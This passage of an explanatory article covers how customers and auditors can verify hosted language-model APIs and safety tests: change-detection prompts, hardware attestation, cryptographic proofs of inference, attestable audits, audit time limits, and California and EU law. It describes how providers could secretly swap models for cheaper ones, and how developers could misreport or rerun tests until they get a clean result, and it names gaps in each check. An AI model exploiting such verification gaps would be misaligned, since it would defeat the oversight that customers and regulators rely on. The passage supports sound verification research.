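The method works only where a provider returns log probabilities. On the marketplace OpenRouter, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by using prompts on which the model is almost undecided between two first tokens, so that even a tiny change to the model affects which one it outputs. This approach fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the customer can't see the first token.

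An alarm doesn't show what changed, which might be the model or only the graphics card. It is still useful to the shop because a new model version is one of the changes that should trigger a retest, and the provider may not announce it.

### Hardware that signs for the software

A provider that recognises an auditor's prompts can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The methods described so far cannot rule this out, but hardware attestation can if the provider cooperates.

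Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that protects its contents even from the owner of the machine. When the processor loads the software, it calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs this hash with a secret key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the hash with the expected one. If the hash also covers the model's weights, the customer knows which model answered.

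This has become cheap. Cai and colleagues measured a model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip. Protection reduced its output by 15% when it handled one request at a time, but by only 3% when it handled 64, which is closer to how providers work. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a loss of 1% to 3% with a good configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. (They work for a vendor in this field.)

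The customer has to trust the chip maker, and the protection has had gaps. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves its own memory and the direct links between H100s unencrypted. The B100 encrypts both. Unencrypted links matter most for the largest models, which don't fit on one chip.

A customer can use the hash to confirm that it is getting the model the developer tested only if the developer has published that model's hash. Otherwise, the customer can confirm only that today's model is the same as yesterday's. A system prompt or sampling setting outside the signed software can also change without affecting the hash.

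### Proving a reply with cryptography

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves a model's replies in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one particular set of weights.
2. It runs the model in whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary decimal arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines.
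3. It produces a proof that these weights, with this prompt and this random seed, give exactly this reply.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without having the weights.

For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics card. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the tokens. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on an ordinary processor core. Older systems were much slower. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

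The shop could pick 300 of its 2 million monthly conversations at random, after the replies have arrived, and ask the provider for proofs of those. If the provider had used other weights in 1% of conversations, there would be a 95% chance that it couldn't produce at least one of the proofs. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so 300 would cost about $19, as long as the provider keeps the prompts and seeds. Proving every conversation would cost $128,000 a month, more than the $120,000 that the assistant saves.

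However, the whole-number version differs slightly from the original model. On a standard set of texts, its most probable next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within 2 percentage points of the originals on knowledge and mathematics benchmarks. The proof covers the whole-number version, so the shop would have to run its release test on that version too.

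*Sable* also isn't zero-knowledge, so its proofs reveal something about the computation. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits open-weight models. Anthropic has built FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret, and has run it on a model with about 400 billion parameters. Solberg says a standard FlashProve proof covers a single token, the most probable one after a 1,024-token passage. It doesn't check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still holds for the shorter reply. Solberg's system competes with FlashProve, but Solberg credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and a design that a computer has formally checked.

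FlashProve can use one commitment for only a limited number of proofs before the weights are at risk. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this limit, so a provider could answer a steady stream of customers. The method needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or about 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

Some methods need far less computation but give customers less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that takes milliseconds. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network. Checking one path could easily miss a change elsewhere.

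Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular model wrote a particular reply. If the assistant promises a forbidden refund, the proof will confirm that the model wrote the promise, but not whether the refund was allowed.

### Confirming that a test took place

A system card may report that a model failed 2% of a safety benchmark, but readers usually have to trust the developer. The developer might have tested an earlier version, left out bad runs or copied the wrong number into the table. OpenAI's researchers once made that copying error with a failure rate in their simulation study. An outside auditor could run the test instead, but the developer doesn't want to share its weights, and the auditor worries that the developer would train on any questions it received.

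Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, solve this by putting both inside a trusted execution environment:

1. The auditor uploads the test program and questions in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with the model. Neither can see what the other has uploaded.
2. The environment runs the test and produces a single result.
3. The chip signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The environment publishes this in a public log.
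4. When a customer later uses the model in another such environment, the environment checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed link to the audit result.

The last step checks both the test and the model's identity. It would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their environment couldn't use a graphics card, so the prototype produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics card. If the shop's 3,000 test conversations averaged 500 tokens each, the test would take nine days instead of two hours. They report the cost as 21.7 times that of running on a graphics card, but by their own prices this is the figure for an ordinary processor without protection. The protected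 version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics card, or about 48 times as much. They expect newer hardware could reduce the overhead to about five times, and the B200 results suggest it could be much lower.

Fitting the model into the environment also required compressing it. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the less compressed model on the graphics card. The chip can certify that one model is a compressed version of another, but not that the two behave alike. If customers use the full model, the signed result applies to a different system from the one they use.

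Readers of a public log could also detect a developer that repeats a test until it gets a clean run, since they could count the attempts. This works only if the developer can't keep failed runs out of the log or practise on similar questions beforehand.

The chip certifies that the program ran, but not that it measures the right thing. If the shop's original test had run in such an environment, the log would contain a signed statement that the grader flagged 0 of 1,000 conversations, which would be true even if the grader misses four out of five failures.

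### Judging the conclusion

A signature cannot show that a model is safe enough to release. Someone has to decide whether the tests covered the right behaviour, whether the graders were accurate, and whether the results justify the claim.

An auditor with access to the developer's records could answer many of the questions that OpenAI's announcements left open, such as how many tests GPT-6 Astra's clean results are based on and how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. Outsiders without that access can replay public chats through a released model, but *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that they typically see only the same interface as ordinary users.

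Even a well-placed auditor can check little about some conclusions. OpenAI's standard for releasing Astra included no number, so no failure rate could show that Astra fell short of it. If OpenAI had required that at most 5% of jailbreak attempts succeed, an auditor could check whether Astra met that limit.

Auditors also have little time. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had three weeks with GPT-5, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose a weakness takes a skilled tester 100 hours to find on average, and the chance of finding it is the same in every hour. One tester who works eight hours a day for eight days has a 47% chance of finding it. Over three weeks, or 15 working days, the chance rises to 70%. If the auditor first thought there was a 50% chance that the weakness existed, a clean result would lower that probability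 to 35% after eight days and to 23% after three weeks. A report of a clean result should therefore include how many people looked and for how long.

Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to express how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A scale like this would help customers because developers could no longer use the word "audited" for both a brief look from outside and a long examination from within.

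Auditors' independence is harder to judge. A developer that chooses its auditors and controls their access can stop inviting the ones who cause trouble, even if it never pays them. People with enough expertise also tend to move between developers and the groups that check them. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment on California's AI law, discloses that since finishing their work on it, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't make their work wrong, but they do suggest that there are few people to choose from.

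Independent auditors will sometimes disagree. Outside groups have already reached different results about GPT-6.2's abilities in biology. If their test runs were public and signed, readers could at least rule out a mix-up over the model version and look for the cause of the difference in the tests.

### What the law lets a finding do

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies ways to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. However, SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit or give any state body the power to approve or block a release. If an auditor found that a developer had broken its own framework, the developer could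 face a fine, but the model could stay on the market.

California still has to decide how detailed these frameworks must be. That will determine how much outsiders can verify, because they can check a stated failure rate but not a promise of "appropriate testing". Singer and colleagues also want the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Otherwise, it would depend on the companies' own experts.

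The European Union's AI Act doesn't require approval before a model's release, but Articles 92 and 93 let the European Commission act afterwards. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. A developer could shut down a model on its own servers within a day, but a recall wouldn't reach downloaded copies of published weights.
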